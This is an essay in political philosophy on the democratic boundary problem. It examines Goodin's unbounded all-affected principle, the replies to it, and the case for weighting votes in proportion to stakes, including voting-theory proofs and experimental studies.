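# Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes: an answer to the unbounded all-affected principle

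## The all-affected principle and why it seems to have no limit

Democracy means rule by the people, so every theory of it needs some account of who the people are. In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the demos, the group entitled to take part in a democratic decision, and what gives anyone the right to settle who belongs. Fair procedures do not solve this problem, because even if a group debates freely, counts every ballot honestly and follows its majority, outsiders may still object that the matter was not the group's to decide.

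Such objections are common in practice. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear power station on the coast across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while Danes had hardly any influence over it. Yet all of Copenhagen lay within forty kilometres of the plant, and Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, argues that Danes would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, but not in Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either electorate a gerrymander, and both could be sincere democrats. In Stockholm, city residents voted on a congestion charge, but the suburban commuters who drove in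 every day did not.

One could accept existing peoples as history has left them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks this concedes too much. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) points out that if democratic theory sets no standard for membership, a community in which one person in a thousand has the vote is no worse on democratic grounds than one in which every adult has it. It would also follow that the campaigns to enfranchise workers and women could not have been campaigns for democracy.

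According to the all-affected principle, the best-known alternative, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. This explains what the Danes could complain about. Arrhenius thinks that many, perhaps most, theorists now writing about the boundary problem endorse some version of the principle.

### From a Roman maxim to a friend in Latin America

The idea is far older than modern democracy. The Codex of the emperor Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, contains the phrase *quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) translates it as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". It began as a rule of private law, as Warren (2017) notes in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, and had nothing to do with elections. Medieval lawyers commonly used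 it, often in a shorter form, quoted in Liberty Matters (2015), that omits *similiter* ("similarly").

In England the maxim moved into politics. Gaines Post, in *A Romano-Canonical Maxim, 'quod omnes tangit,' in Bracton*, traced its influence on the thirteenth-century jurist Henry de Bracton, and suggested a link from there to the writs in which the king told communities to send representatives to Parliament. Edward I's 1295 summons to the Archbishop of Canterbury opens with an appeal to "a most just law, established by the careful providence of sacred princes" (translated in the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Three Summonses to the Parliament of 1295*). That law is the Roman maxim, as the heading to the same writ on The ORB shows.

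The modern principle lacks two features of the old wording. The old wording required approval by all, which, read literally, is closer to giving each person a veto than a vote. It also applied only to people whom a matter touches "similarly", and so left open what to do when a matter affects some people heavily and others hardly at all.

Many writers credit the modern usage to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and that it lay behind slogans such as "No taxation without representation". But he also saw that it raised difficult questions. If three people in one city have the same interest in its schools but quite different interests in its zoning, should two of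 them vote on schools but not on zoning? Should people who pay more tax have more voice, since a tax decision affects them more? A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that people in his country should be allowed to vote in United States elections because American politics has profound consequences for them. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the jest as absurd, but Goodin, who quotes the passage in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), thinks Dahl clearly found it troubling.

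The friend's claim is fairly modest because it rests on large effects that American governments have actually had on a particular country. Goodin's own argument doesn't depend on such effects and applies much more widely.

### From actual effects to possible ones

Goodin published the argument in 2007, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. It starts from the question of what people must be affected by to have a vote. The obvious answer is the decision that is eventually made, but then identifying the voters requires knowing the result, which doesn't exist until they have voted. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If the first option wins, only A is affected, so only A should have voted. If the second wins, the same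 is true of B.

Because of this circle, an electorate's own decision can disqualify it. Suppose the options are a waste dump beside A's house and one beside B's. If only A votes, A will choose the dump beside B, so B is the one affected and A should not have voted. If only B votes, the reverse happens.

The natural repair is to give both of them a vote, because each had something to lose whichever way the choice went. Under this revised test, a person is entitled to a say if any of the options would affect them, even if that option doesn't win.

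Goodin then turns to the list of options. Whoever limited the choice to A's street and B's left out a site near C and a proposal to spend the money on recycling instead. That was also a decision, and it affected C a good deal. If the principle applies to decisions, it also applies to decisions about what goes on the agenda and who may propose one. Goodin's 2011 version therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The word "probably" narrows this less than it seems to, because it refers to how likely an option would be to affect someone if it were adopted, not to how likely the option is to be adopted.

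The principle then sets no limit on who gets a say. As Lagerspetz observes in retelling the argument, a public body could have spent any dollar or hour on a different purpose, and that purpose would have helped someone somewhere. Goodin concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would have a vote "on virtually everything virtually everywhere".

Goodin says that including people with nothing at stake would do no harm. If people vote on their interests, those with no interest in the matter will vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz gives the example of a thousand people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not, with the million splitting about evenly. But a million independent coin-flips rarely split exactly in half, and the typical gap between the two sides is around a thousand votes, as large as the whole affected group. If the thousand divide 600 to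 400, the million will overturn their choice roughly 42 times in 100. Even if the thousand are unanimous, it will happen about 16 times in 100. Lagerspetz makes a different and probably stronger objection, which is that real people do not vote at random on other people's affairs. They bring prejudices, mistaken ideas of their own interest, and opinions about how their neighbours should live, so a minority's control over its own life would depend on what the majority happened to prefer. If over-inclusion did no harm, a large country could annex a small one, give its people the vote, and leave them with no democratic grievance.

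### The objection, and four ways to resist it

Warren classes critics' use of the argument against the principle as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a view by drawing an intolerable conclusion from it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it.
2. A decision affects, in the relevant sense, everyone whose interests would be touched by any option that anyone could have put on the agenda.
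3. For nearly every decision, some such option would touch the interests of nearly everyone.
4. To have a say is to have a vote, equal to everyone else's.
5. Therefore nearly everyone in the world should have an equal vote on nearly every decision.

The critic adds that the conclusion is absurd and so rejects the principle. A defender can accept the conclusion, narrow what counts as affected, replace the principle with another, or keep it but vary how much say each person gets.

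Goodin accepts the conclusion, at least as an ideal, but grants that it may be politically impossible to achieve, and that pursuing it in the world as it is may even be undesirable because people care so little about distant strangers. Goodin also argues that the ideal is less outlandish than it sounds, since dividing electorates by geography made sense when people dealt mostly with their neighbours but makes less sense as their dealings spread. Goodin (2010) responds in *Global democracy* to those who dismiss a worldwide franchise as wildly unrealistic by noting that the Reform Acts, which widened the British electorate, came very late in Britain's democratization.

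Lagerspetz has a good answer to this. People adopted the principle to draw boundaries, but Goodin's version ideally has none. Trying to get as close to the ideal as possible does not solve the problem. If all humanity cannot decide a matter together, it does not follow that a state should decide it rather than a town, because the reasons against a world vote may count equally against a national one. Accepting the conclusion therefore keeps the principle consistent but largely defeats its purpose.

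Arrhenius attacks the premise about possible agendas. He is responding to the political theorist David Miller, who had raised the circularity problem with a case like this one. Group X must choose between two policies. The first benefits X by 10 units and harms Y by 10; the second benefits X by 5 and leaves Y where it was. Miller thought that whether Y is affected depends on which policy wins. Arrhenius replies that whichever policy wins, Y has 10 units at stake and X has 5, because those are the differences between the two outcomes for each group. This removes the circularity by considering only the choice people actually face, without any appeal to possible agendas.

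But it still leaves power with whoever writes the list of options. If the second policy also cost Y 10, Y would have nothing at stake between the two and would get no say, even though a third policy, which X never put forward, would have spared Y altogether. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg 2020) closes this gap by including in the demos everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. Leaving an option off the ballot then excludes nobody, so long as the state could have chosen it. This test also makes the demos grow with the state's reach, so the more a government can do to foreigners, the more of them it may have to include.

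Warren narrows the interests that count instead of the options. He counts only effects on a person's self-determination and self-development, and says this removes the absurdity. The test does exclude trivial effects. For instance, it gives Icelanders no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, an example from Arrhenius. But it doesn't seem to exclude Dahl's friend, because American decisions on war, trade or credit can affect how people in Latin America are able to live, and Warren wants to protect just that kind of interest.

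Others replace the principle, usually with the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone bound by a government's laws or subject to its coercion should have a say in making those laws. It gives people a say because a government has authority over them, so being affected by its decisions from elsewhere is not enough. Lagerspetz finds this principle in the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges's argument that women who had the right to mount the scaffold should also have the right to enter the legislature.

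Much of the appeal of subjection is that it gives citizens a claim most foreigners seem to lack, but it may not set a firm limit either. Arrhenius notes that Sweden's seat belt law binds even a person who never travels by car, because they would be liable to prosecution if they did travel without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could face trial. One can tighten the definition, for instance by requiring that a government's coercive institutions can reach the person, but then the principle gives no say to people who are harmed by a foreign decision but not bound by it. Fung and Gray take a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather, but others get worse storms, and the people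 there are not subject to Texan law.

Some theorists who doubt the all-affected principle would use it for a different purpose, or drop both principles. Owen (2012) argues in *Constituting the Polity, Constituting the Demos* that people affected by a decision are owed a justification for it, while membership of an established polity belongs to those subject to it. Miklosi (2012) argues in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* that the wrong in the troubling cases is inequality between the parties, and that exclusion from the vote adds nothing to it. Miller would favour whatever units best promote political equality and solidarity among their members.

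### How much say, and of what kind

The remaining reply is that the all-affected principle gives affected people a say but doesn't itself require that they have an equal vote. "A say" can mean at least three things.

A vote gives a person a formal share in determining the result, which they can use even if they have lost the argument. Being heard is weaker, because decision makers may listen to a person who speaks at a council meeting, publishes an opinion or marches in protest, and then do as they planned. Having one's interests considered is weaker still, because the person need not do anything. Fung and Gray call this a passive form of influence, and give the example of a law that requires decision makers to review the effects of what they do. A person can benefit from such a review without knowing about it, but depends entirely on the knowledge and good faith of whoever carries it out.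 For the Danes opposite Barsebäck, these three forms of influence would have meant a ballot on the site, a right to address the Swedish authorities, and a paragraph in a Swedish safety assessment.

Much of the ridicule aimed at the principle depends on confusing a say with a vote. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will importantly affect all of them, but the five of them clearly should not vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the suitors can have a say without having a vote, since they may plead their case and send poems, and she may ignore them and decide alone.

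Votes can also differ in weight. Under the proportionality principle, power over a decision should be divided in proportion to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much better or worse their interests fare under one option than under another. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö thinks this fits the rationale of democracy better than equal shares do, if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Fung and Gray call it the more natural reading of the all-affected principle, though harder to put into practice. A worldwide franchise is much less alarming if votes are weighted this way. Arrhenius would also reduce people's influence where their stake is only probable, and he expects that the vast majority of people would have no influence or almost none on most decisions.

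Even if each person's say is close to none, the total can be large. If eight billion people each had one millionth of a vote, together they would have eight thousand votes, enough to outvote a town of five thousand on its own bypass if most of them leaned the same way.

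## The case for dividing power in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey give the proportionality principle its fullest defence in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They write, "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By power they mean any kind of institutional influence, such as a vote, a veto or a right to leave. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself entitle a person to more power.

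Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, make the arithmetic explicit. A person's voting weight on a decision is their own stake divided by the sum of everyone's stakes:

weight of person *i* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

If a decision makes a difference of 10 units to one person and 1 unit to each of ninety others, the first person has a tenth of the total weight and each of the others has a hundredth.

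Democratic theorists usually treat who belongs to the demos and how much power each member should have as separate questions. Dividing power in proportion to stakes settles both. Anyone with a stake in a decision gets some weight, and anyone with no stake gets none, which puts them outside the demos for that decision. Equal voting is the special case in which everyone has about the same at stake, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is roughly true of citizens in a national election. They also point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, since insiders got one vote each and outsiders got none.

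Dividing power in proportion to stakes would make Goodin's worldwide electorate much less absurd, since a farmer in Peru would have almost no say in decisions about Stockholm's buses, while a daily passenger would have a good deal.

Weighting also reduces the harm done by drawing the boundary in the wrong place. In the Stockholm vote on the congestion charge, about 53 per cent of city voters said yes. Fourteen surrounding municipalities then held referendums, in which about 60 per cent of voters said no. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, notes that the combined count would have been about 52.5 per cent against. The boundary therefore determined the result, because every vote counted equally. If votes were weighted by stakes, adding a few thousand suburbanites who drive into town once a year would change very little, and people would argue about how much the regular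 commuters had at stake.

Under the proportionality principle, it is correct for the rest of the world to outvote a town on its own bypass if the outsiders' tiny stakes are real and together exceed the town's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle calls for some kind of world government, because many issues now have worldwide consequences.

### The arguments from respect and autonomy

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle needs justification, and they give three arguments for it. One is about results. Under certain assumptions, a vote weighted by stakes selects the option that does the most good overall. The other two are about how a decision procedure treats people.

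Equal respect is usually a reason for giving people equal votes. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, for example, argues that equal consideration of people's interests requires equal power over the matters they must settle together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept Christiano's starting point but conclude that power should be proportional to people's stakes.

1. The institutions that people share should show them equal respect, and so should give equal consideration to their interests.
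2. To consider interests equally is to give a large interest more attention than a small one, whoever has it.
3. If votes are equal and stakes are not, many people with little at stake can override a few people with a great deal at stake.
4. So equal votes give interests equal consideration only when stakes are roughly equal.
5. Where stakes differ, people with more at stake should therefore have more power.

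They add that a system can show everyone equal respect but little of it. A country that settled every village's affairs by national vote would treat all villagers alike, but it would show each of them more respect by letting each village run its own affairs.

Premise 2 is the most open to dispute. Someone could reply that people are owed equal standing as joint rulers of the place they live in, and that this standing doesn't depend on their interests. The conclusion is also weaker than the principle, since it says that power should rise with stakes but not that it should rise in exact proportion. For Brighouse and Fleurbaey, the positive relation between power and stakes is essential, but exact proportionality is not.

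The argument from autonomy starts with decisions that affect only one person.

1. People have more control over their own lives if they alone decide the matters that affect only them.
2. By extension, when a matter affects several people, it is better for their autonomy if those with more at stake have more power over it.
3. If everyone had equal power over every decision, all would be equally autonomous, but only to a low degree, because the collective would rule each of them in everything.
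4. Moving from there to power in proportion to stakes would increase people's autonomy.
5. So power should be in proportion to stakes.

Angell and Huseby base their whole case on autonomy. They think people should direct their own lives and at least share in making the collective decisions that shape those lives. They do not want to maximise total autonomy, since that could justify taking the vote from a few people to make many others freer.

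This argument is much more convincing for small groups than for large ones. Among five flatmates, someone with half the voting weight has real control over what happens. In an electorate of ten million, a person whose vote counts three times has about three ten-millionths of the weight instead of one ten-millionth, and has almost no control in either case. Weighting can still protect a badly affected minority in a large electorate, but it does so by giving power to the minority as a group, which improves its members' prospects but gives each of them very little control.

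### Rights as decisions in which one person has the whole stake

If one person has all the stake in a decision, the formula gives that person all the power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this to explain individual rights. In their view, only the person concerned has a stake in what they think, where they go, or whether anyone beats them, so a majority that voted on such matters would be taking power it had no claim to. They explain the freedom of groups in the same way, as control over joint activities in which only the members have a stake.

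Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive both democracy and rights from the principle that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, whereas many theorists see a tension between the two and treat rights as limits imposed on the majority from outside. They also use the principle to explain why rights have limits. A government may restrict people's movements to prevent crime, pollution or congestion, because other people also have something at stake.

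However, very few choices affect only one person. Arrhenius gives the example of someone so disgusted by what a neighbour reads, or does in bed, that their well-being is seriously at stake. This person has a stake by an ordinary measure of well-being, yet it seems they should have no power over the neighbour. Defenders of weighting can exclude such interests when they define a stake, and Angell and Huseby assume a moral filter that removes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. But whoever designs a filter to exclude the disgusted person must already believe that people have a right to choose what they read, and the theory was supposed to explain that right.

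Nozick's four suitors are a harder case, because wanting to marry someone is not offensive. Strict proportionality would give each of them a small share in the woman's decision. Arrhenius avoids this by treating her choice of husband as so vital an interest that she should have a veto, which is plausible but is no longer proportionality. The idea of a sole stake therefore describes well what many rights have in common, but it works less well as their foundation, because it applies only after someone has decided which effects on other people to ignore.

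### Three people and three decisions

Angell and Huseby use an example to show what equal votes can do to people with unequal stakes. A, B and C vote on three proposals. Proposal X matters immensely to A and very little to B and C. Likewise, Y matters mainly to B and Z mainly to C. Each person supports the proposal that matters most to them and opposes the other two. Angell and Huseby give no figures, but we can set each large stake at 10 units and each small one at 1.

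| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stake) | Yes (10) | No (1) | No (1) |
| B (stake) | No (1) | Yes (10) | No (1) |
| C (stake) | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (10) |
| Equal votes | Fails 1 to 2 | Fails 1 to 2 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| Weighted votes | Passes 10 to 2 | Passes 10 to 2 | Passes 10 to 2 |

With equal votes, each person loses on the matter they care about most, whereas with weighted votes all three proposals pass. Each person then gains 10 units from one proposal and loses 1 unit from each of the other two, ending up 8 units better off than if all three had failed.

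The example depends on A's stake in X being larger than B's and C's combined, and likewise for the other two proposals. If the small stakes were 6 units instead of 1, weighted voting would also defeat all three proposals, each by 12 to 10. That seems right, because if all three passed, each person would gain 10 units and lose 12.

When A's stake does exceed the other two combined, A alone decides on X. B and C have weight in that decision but no voting power, because their votes can never change the result. In this example, weighting in effect gives each person control of their own proposal.

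Berndt Rasmussen describes a larger case in which no individual controls the outcome. A pub asks its customers to vote on three questions about Friday night. A third of them desperately want to watch football, another third strongly oppose an entrance fee, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite. With equal votes, the pub therefore ends up with golf on the television, an entrance fee and a smoky room, so nobody comes. Under weighted voting, each group would win on its own issue, provided its members' combined stakes in that issue exceeded everyone else's.

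These cases count against giving people an equal vote on every question, but they do not show that some people should have more votes in total than others. Goodin and Tanasoca, whose proposal Angell and Huseby discuss at length, would give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among the decisions that affect them. If A puts ten-twelfths of a vote on X and one-twelfth on each of the others, and B and C do the equivalent, all three proposals also pass under this scheme.

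The two schemes differ when one person has more at stake overall than another. Goodin and Tanasoca think that extra votes for people with more material interests would violate democratic equality. Angell and Huseby reply with the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with someone in Australia and begin to care about Australian rules on borders and citizenship. France is the more powerful country, so Albert already has more power over the world than Brita. To make their totals equal, Australia would have to give him a smaller vote than hers, although both have the same things at stake. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism because it equalises votes for their own sake and ignores what votes do for people's lives. This is a good objection to equalising power over the world, but it is less effective against a simpler rule that gives everyone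 the same number of votes to divide, however powerful their country is.

### Whether a smaller vote is an insult

Many people value "one person, one vote" partly as a public statement that nobody is anybody's inferior. Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny are relational egalitarians, meaning they think justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and they object that unequal voting weights would make those relations unequal. Li (2022) argues that theories of egalitarian justice generally depend on the idea that people have equal moral standing, so a theory that rejects equal votes on principle is implausible.

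The best-known scheme of unequal votes gives this objection a lot of force. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving every educated person several votes because he thought educated people understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call Mill's scheme unacceptable, but they deny that its failure discredits every other kind of unequal vote.

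Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for technical knowledge and for moral judgement for separate reasons. An engineer may know better than others whether a dam will hold, but this gives the engineer no right to represent the people living below it, and no special understanding of their interests or inclination to advance them. Experts may properly have more influence in debate, because the voters they persuade with good reasons still exercise the power. Any measure of moral judgement would be highly controversial, and most people would suffer if the state publicly declared their judgement to be poor. They therefore accept only a minimum level of competence, above which competence makes no difference to anyone's vote, and the state must be able to defend its test for that minimum in public. Their main example is age, an imprecise test that carries no stigma because nearly everyone fails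 it as a child and passes it later.

Weighting by stakes avoids part of the complaint against Mill. His scheme ranks people, and an uneducated person would have the lower rank in every election. A small stake reflects how one decision affects someone, and the same person may have a large stake in the next. In Angell and Huseby's example, everyone has the large vote once and the small vote twice. Stakes also don't depend on merit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that prisoners should usually keep the vote because political decisions will still affect them, especially after their release, whatever rights they have forfeited. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* responds to Anderson and Kolodny by arguing that people with different voting weights can still relate as moral and social equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones.

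But this defence is much weaker if the same people nearly always have the small vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves mention that older electoral systems excluded people without property, partly on the ground that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. That was a kind of weighting by stakes, and the people it excluded had good reason to feel insulted.

Angell and Huseby deny that their scheme would let the rich dominate in this way. They argue that having a large sum at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that a billionaire's loss on one investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a place its way of life depends on. They also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. But they concede that some rich people have so many interests that they would have more influence in total than some poor people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can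 go further, since they allow a definition of stakes that gives priority to the worst-off.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey ignore differences in competence above the minimum because nobody can measure them in a publicly defensible way. But if officials cannot publicly defend their measurements of stakes either, the same reasoning leads back to equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that people often know roughly how large the stakes are, even when they don't know how anyone will vote. That is believable for the neighbours of a planned airport, but much less so for an income tax reform, where an official would have to tell some citizens that the matter concerned them less than they thought.

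There may be a less demanding ideal for those who dislike both options. In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) distinguish the view that everyone should have an equal say in political matters from the view that everyone should have enough of a say. If having enough is what matters, a smaller vote is not wrong in itself. But someone with a millionth of a vote on every question could still complain of having too little say, even if that fraction accurately reflected their stakes.

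### Whether people would accept weighted votes

*Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell, 2011) reports two experiments. In the one more relevant to stakes, 102 psychology and education students at the University of Latvia read about a building project in a city neighbourhood, then ranked five ways of distributing votes by how fair, wise and good for society they thought each was.

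| Votes for each resident | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks next to the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rest of the district | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest of the city | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some students learned only where the residents lived. Others read that the project would lower the value of flats, by €20,000 in the nearest blocks and €2,000 in the rest of the district, and a third group read that it would raise their value. Overall the students ranked D and E highest, with no significant difference between them. A and B came next, and C came last. Students who read about flat values liked E more and B less than those who did not. Whether the residents stood to gain or lose made no significant difference.

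So these students preferred to give more votes to people with more at stake, but none of their options was close to proportional. Under proportionality, people losing €20,000, €2,000 and nothing would have votes in the ratio 10 to 1 to 0, whereas E uses 3 to 2 to 1, which gives a vote even to people with no financial stake. Dimdins and colleagues suggest that people may be averse to excluding anyone. The overall rankings offer only weak support for this, because D excludes most of the city and did about as well as E. The students were also judging an imaginary city, and none of them had to give up any of their own voting weight.

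In the other experiment, thirty psychology students at Stockholm University voted on ten local issues under three systems. Ordinary voting gave them one vote on each issue. A second system let them save unused votes for other issues, and a third gave them a hundred votes to distribute as they liked. Under each system, every student had the same number of votes, so the experiment was closer to Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal than to weighting votes by stakes. On a ten-point scale of justice, the students gave ordinary voting 6.9 and the flexible systems 5.7 and 6.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. Later, 28 of the students rated the three sets of results without knowing which system had produced which. They rated the flexible systems' results slightly higher, at 7.0 and 6.9 compared with 6.5 for ordinary voting, although the same option won on each issue under all three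 systems. Dimdins and colleagues advise caution about such a small difference.

In the Latvian study, the researchers supplied the figures for each group of residents, and the students had no reason to dispute them. Dimdins and colleagues think weighted voting could work in practice only if everyone saw the definition of a stake as fair.

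## What weighted majority voting achieves, and under which assumptions

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument from results depends on a theorem about weighted majority rule, under which the option with more total voting weight behind it wins. The proof is short and correct, so the interesting questions are about the theorem's assumptions.

### The theorem and its proof

Let I(x) be a number for how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises with I. In a vote between x and y, each person receives this weight:

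weight on x against y = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

The vertical bars mean the absolute value of the difference. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, if everyone votes for whichever option is better for them, weighted majority rule ranks the options by the sum of everyone's f(I).

1. People who do better under x vote for x, and people who do better under y vote for y. Anyone who does equally well under both has no weight.
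2. The votes for x add up to what x's supporters gain, measured in f(I), if x wins instead of y. The votes for y add up to what y's supporters lose.
3. Subtracting the votes for y from the votes for x therefore gives the sum of f(I(x)) over everyone minus the sum of f(I(y)) over everyone.
4. So x gets more votes than y exactly when x has the higher sum.
5. This is true of every pair of options, so the results of all the pairwise votes follow the order of the sums.

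In the simplest version, f(I) = I, so a person's weight is their stake, and the option with the largest total of interests wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a concave f, which rises more slowly as I gets higher, so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. Suppose x leaves a rich person at 121 and a poor person at 9, while y leaves them at 100 and 25. The rich person has 21 units at stake and the poor person has 16, so x wins under the simplest version. If f is the square root, the rich person's weight is 11 − 10 = 1, the poor person's is 5 − 3 = 2, and y wins. A more sharply curved f gives the worse off more priority, up to any finite degree. But the rule still adds weights, so enough tiny stakes can outweigh a few large ones.

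Berndt Rasmussen shows that the same proof works for several other standards of a good outcome if stakes are redefined to match. If the standard is how well the worst-off person fares, for example, only that person gets a vote. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one standard to another, and whoever sets the weights has already chosen the standard that the vote will implement.

### How weights remove a voting cycle

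Majority voting can produce cycles when there are three or more options. In this example, f(I) = I, and the numbers show how well each voter fares under each option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

With equal votes, A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1, so whichever option the group picks, most of its members would prefer another. With weighted votes, B beats A by 10 to 8, B beats C by 8 to 5, and A beats C by 10 to 9. The resulting order, B, A, C, matches the totals, and each winning margin equals the difference between the two options' totals.

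Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain that such cycles arise because a different majority forms on each question, and some of these majorities have less at stake than the people they outvote. Here, voters 1 and 3 together have 8 units at stake when they impose A on voter 2, who has 10. Voters 2 and 3 together have 9 when they impose C on voter 1, who also has 10.

Each pair of options needs its own set of weights. Voter 2, for example, has a weight of 10 on A against B but 2 on B against C. If officials tried to save work by giving each voter a single weight, equal to the gap between that voter's best and worst options, the weights would be 10, 10 and 5. Any two voters could then outvote the third, and the cycle would return. Ten options make 45 pairs, so each voter would need 45 weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this may be tedious, and offer the principle as a guideline for cases where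 nobody can apply it in full.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet four reasonable-looking conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, must not make one person a dictator, must respect unanimous preferences, and must rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. Weighted majority rule breaks the last condition, because two groups with identical rankings but different stakes can get different results. Berndt Rasmussen thinks the results should differ in such cases, because people's stakes are relevant to what they should decide.

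### Rae's argument from self-interest

The theorem judges a voting rule by its results for the whole group. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule a single self-interested person would choose. As Berndt Rasmussen reconstructs the argument, this person wants to get their own way as often as possible but knows nothing about which proposals will come up or which factions will form. They don't get their way when a proposal they support fails or one they oppose passes. Requiring more votes to pass a proposal makes the first outcome more common and the second less common.

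With three voters, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, the chances are as follows.

| Votes needed to pass | Supports it, but it fails | Opposes it, but it passes | Either disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Simple majority gives a person who could turn out to be any of the voters the best chance of being satisfied, because it never disappoints more people than it satisfies.

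Rae counted all disappointments as equally bad. He also considered someone who minds an unwanted change twice as much as a missed improvement, and who should therefore prefer a two-thirds rule. But he set aside the wider problem that some decisions matter more to a person than others, because he saw no way to meaningfully quantify the difference.

Berndt Rasmussen addresses that problem by also hiding from the chooser how much they will have at stake in each decision. The chooser knows only that they will hold some part of the total stake, and wants as much of it as possible to end up on the winning side. Rae's argument then applies with units of stake in place of voters. Weighted majority rule, which requires a majority of stakes, puts the most units on the winning side.

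This argument assumes that the chooser is neutral about risk. Someone who especially feared a ruinous loss might want more protection than a proportional vote gives them. The argument also weakens once people know their own position, since anyone about to lose a vote has a selfish reason to reject the rule. Berndt Rasmussen accepts this and concludes that even self-interested people should want the rule to be enforced.

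A more general version of Rae's result, which Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) call the Rae-Taylor-Fleurbaey theorem in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, holds for any set of weights. If each voter's chance of getting their way is multiplied by their weight and the results are added up, weighted majority rules are exactly the rules that maximise the total. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui add a result for people who have no idea how likely anyone is to support a proposal. A weighted majority rule with no negative weights and no possibility of ties guarantees that at least one voter gets their way more than half the time, and no other rule does. A two-thirds rule, for example, lacks this guarantee. If each member of a very large electorate has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, the rule will nearly always defeat it, and every voter will get their way only about 40 per cent of the time.

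A dictatorship also passes this test, since it is a weighted majority rule in which one person has all the weight. So the results of Nakada and colleagues support adding up weights but not making them proportional to stakes.

### Why vote if officials already know the stakes?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who know everyone's stakes still can't work out the best option from that alone, because the size of a person's stake doesn't show which option is better for that person. A vote provides that information. A city that plans to close a shopping street to cars may know that the shopkeepers have more at stake than people across town, without knowing whether the shopkeepers expect to gain or lose customers.

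This reply works only if officials can estimate the size of a stake without first working out its direction, for example from how close someone lives to the street. An official who calculated I(x) and I(y) separately would already know which was higher. Giving priority to the worse off makes it harder still to separate size from direction. If a reform would move a person at 25 either up to 34 or down to 16, the stake is 9 units either way. But if f is the square root, the weight is about 0.83 for the gain and 1 for the loss, so the official cannot set the exact weight without knowing the direction.

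In some of the clearest cases of unequal stakes, it is also fairly obvious which side has more at stake. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, discuss a proposal to allow taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to make room for more affordable housing. They imagine a referendum in which 10 per cent of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, with 100 units at stake each, and 90 per cent are homeowners worried about property values, with 1 unit each. With equal votes, the proposal loses by 90 to 10, although for every hundred residents its supporters have 1,000 units at stake and its opponents have 90.

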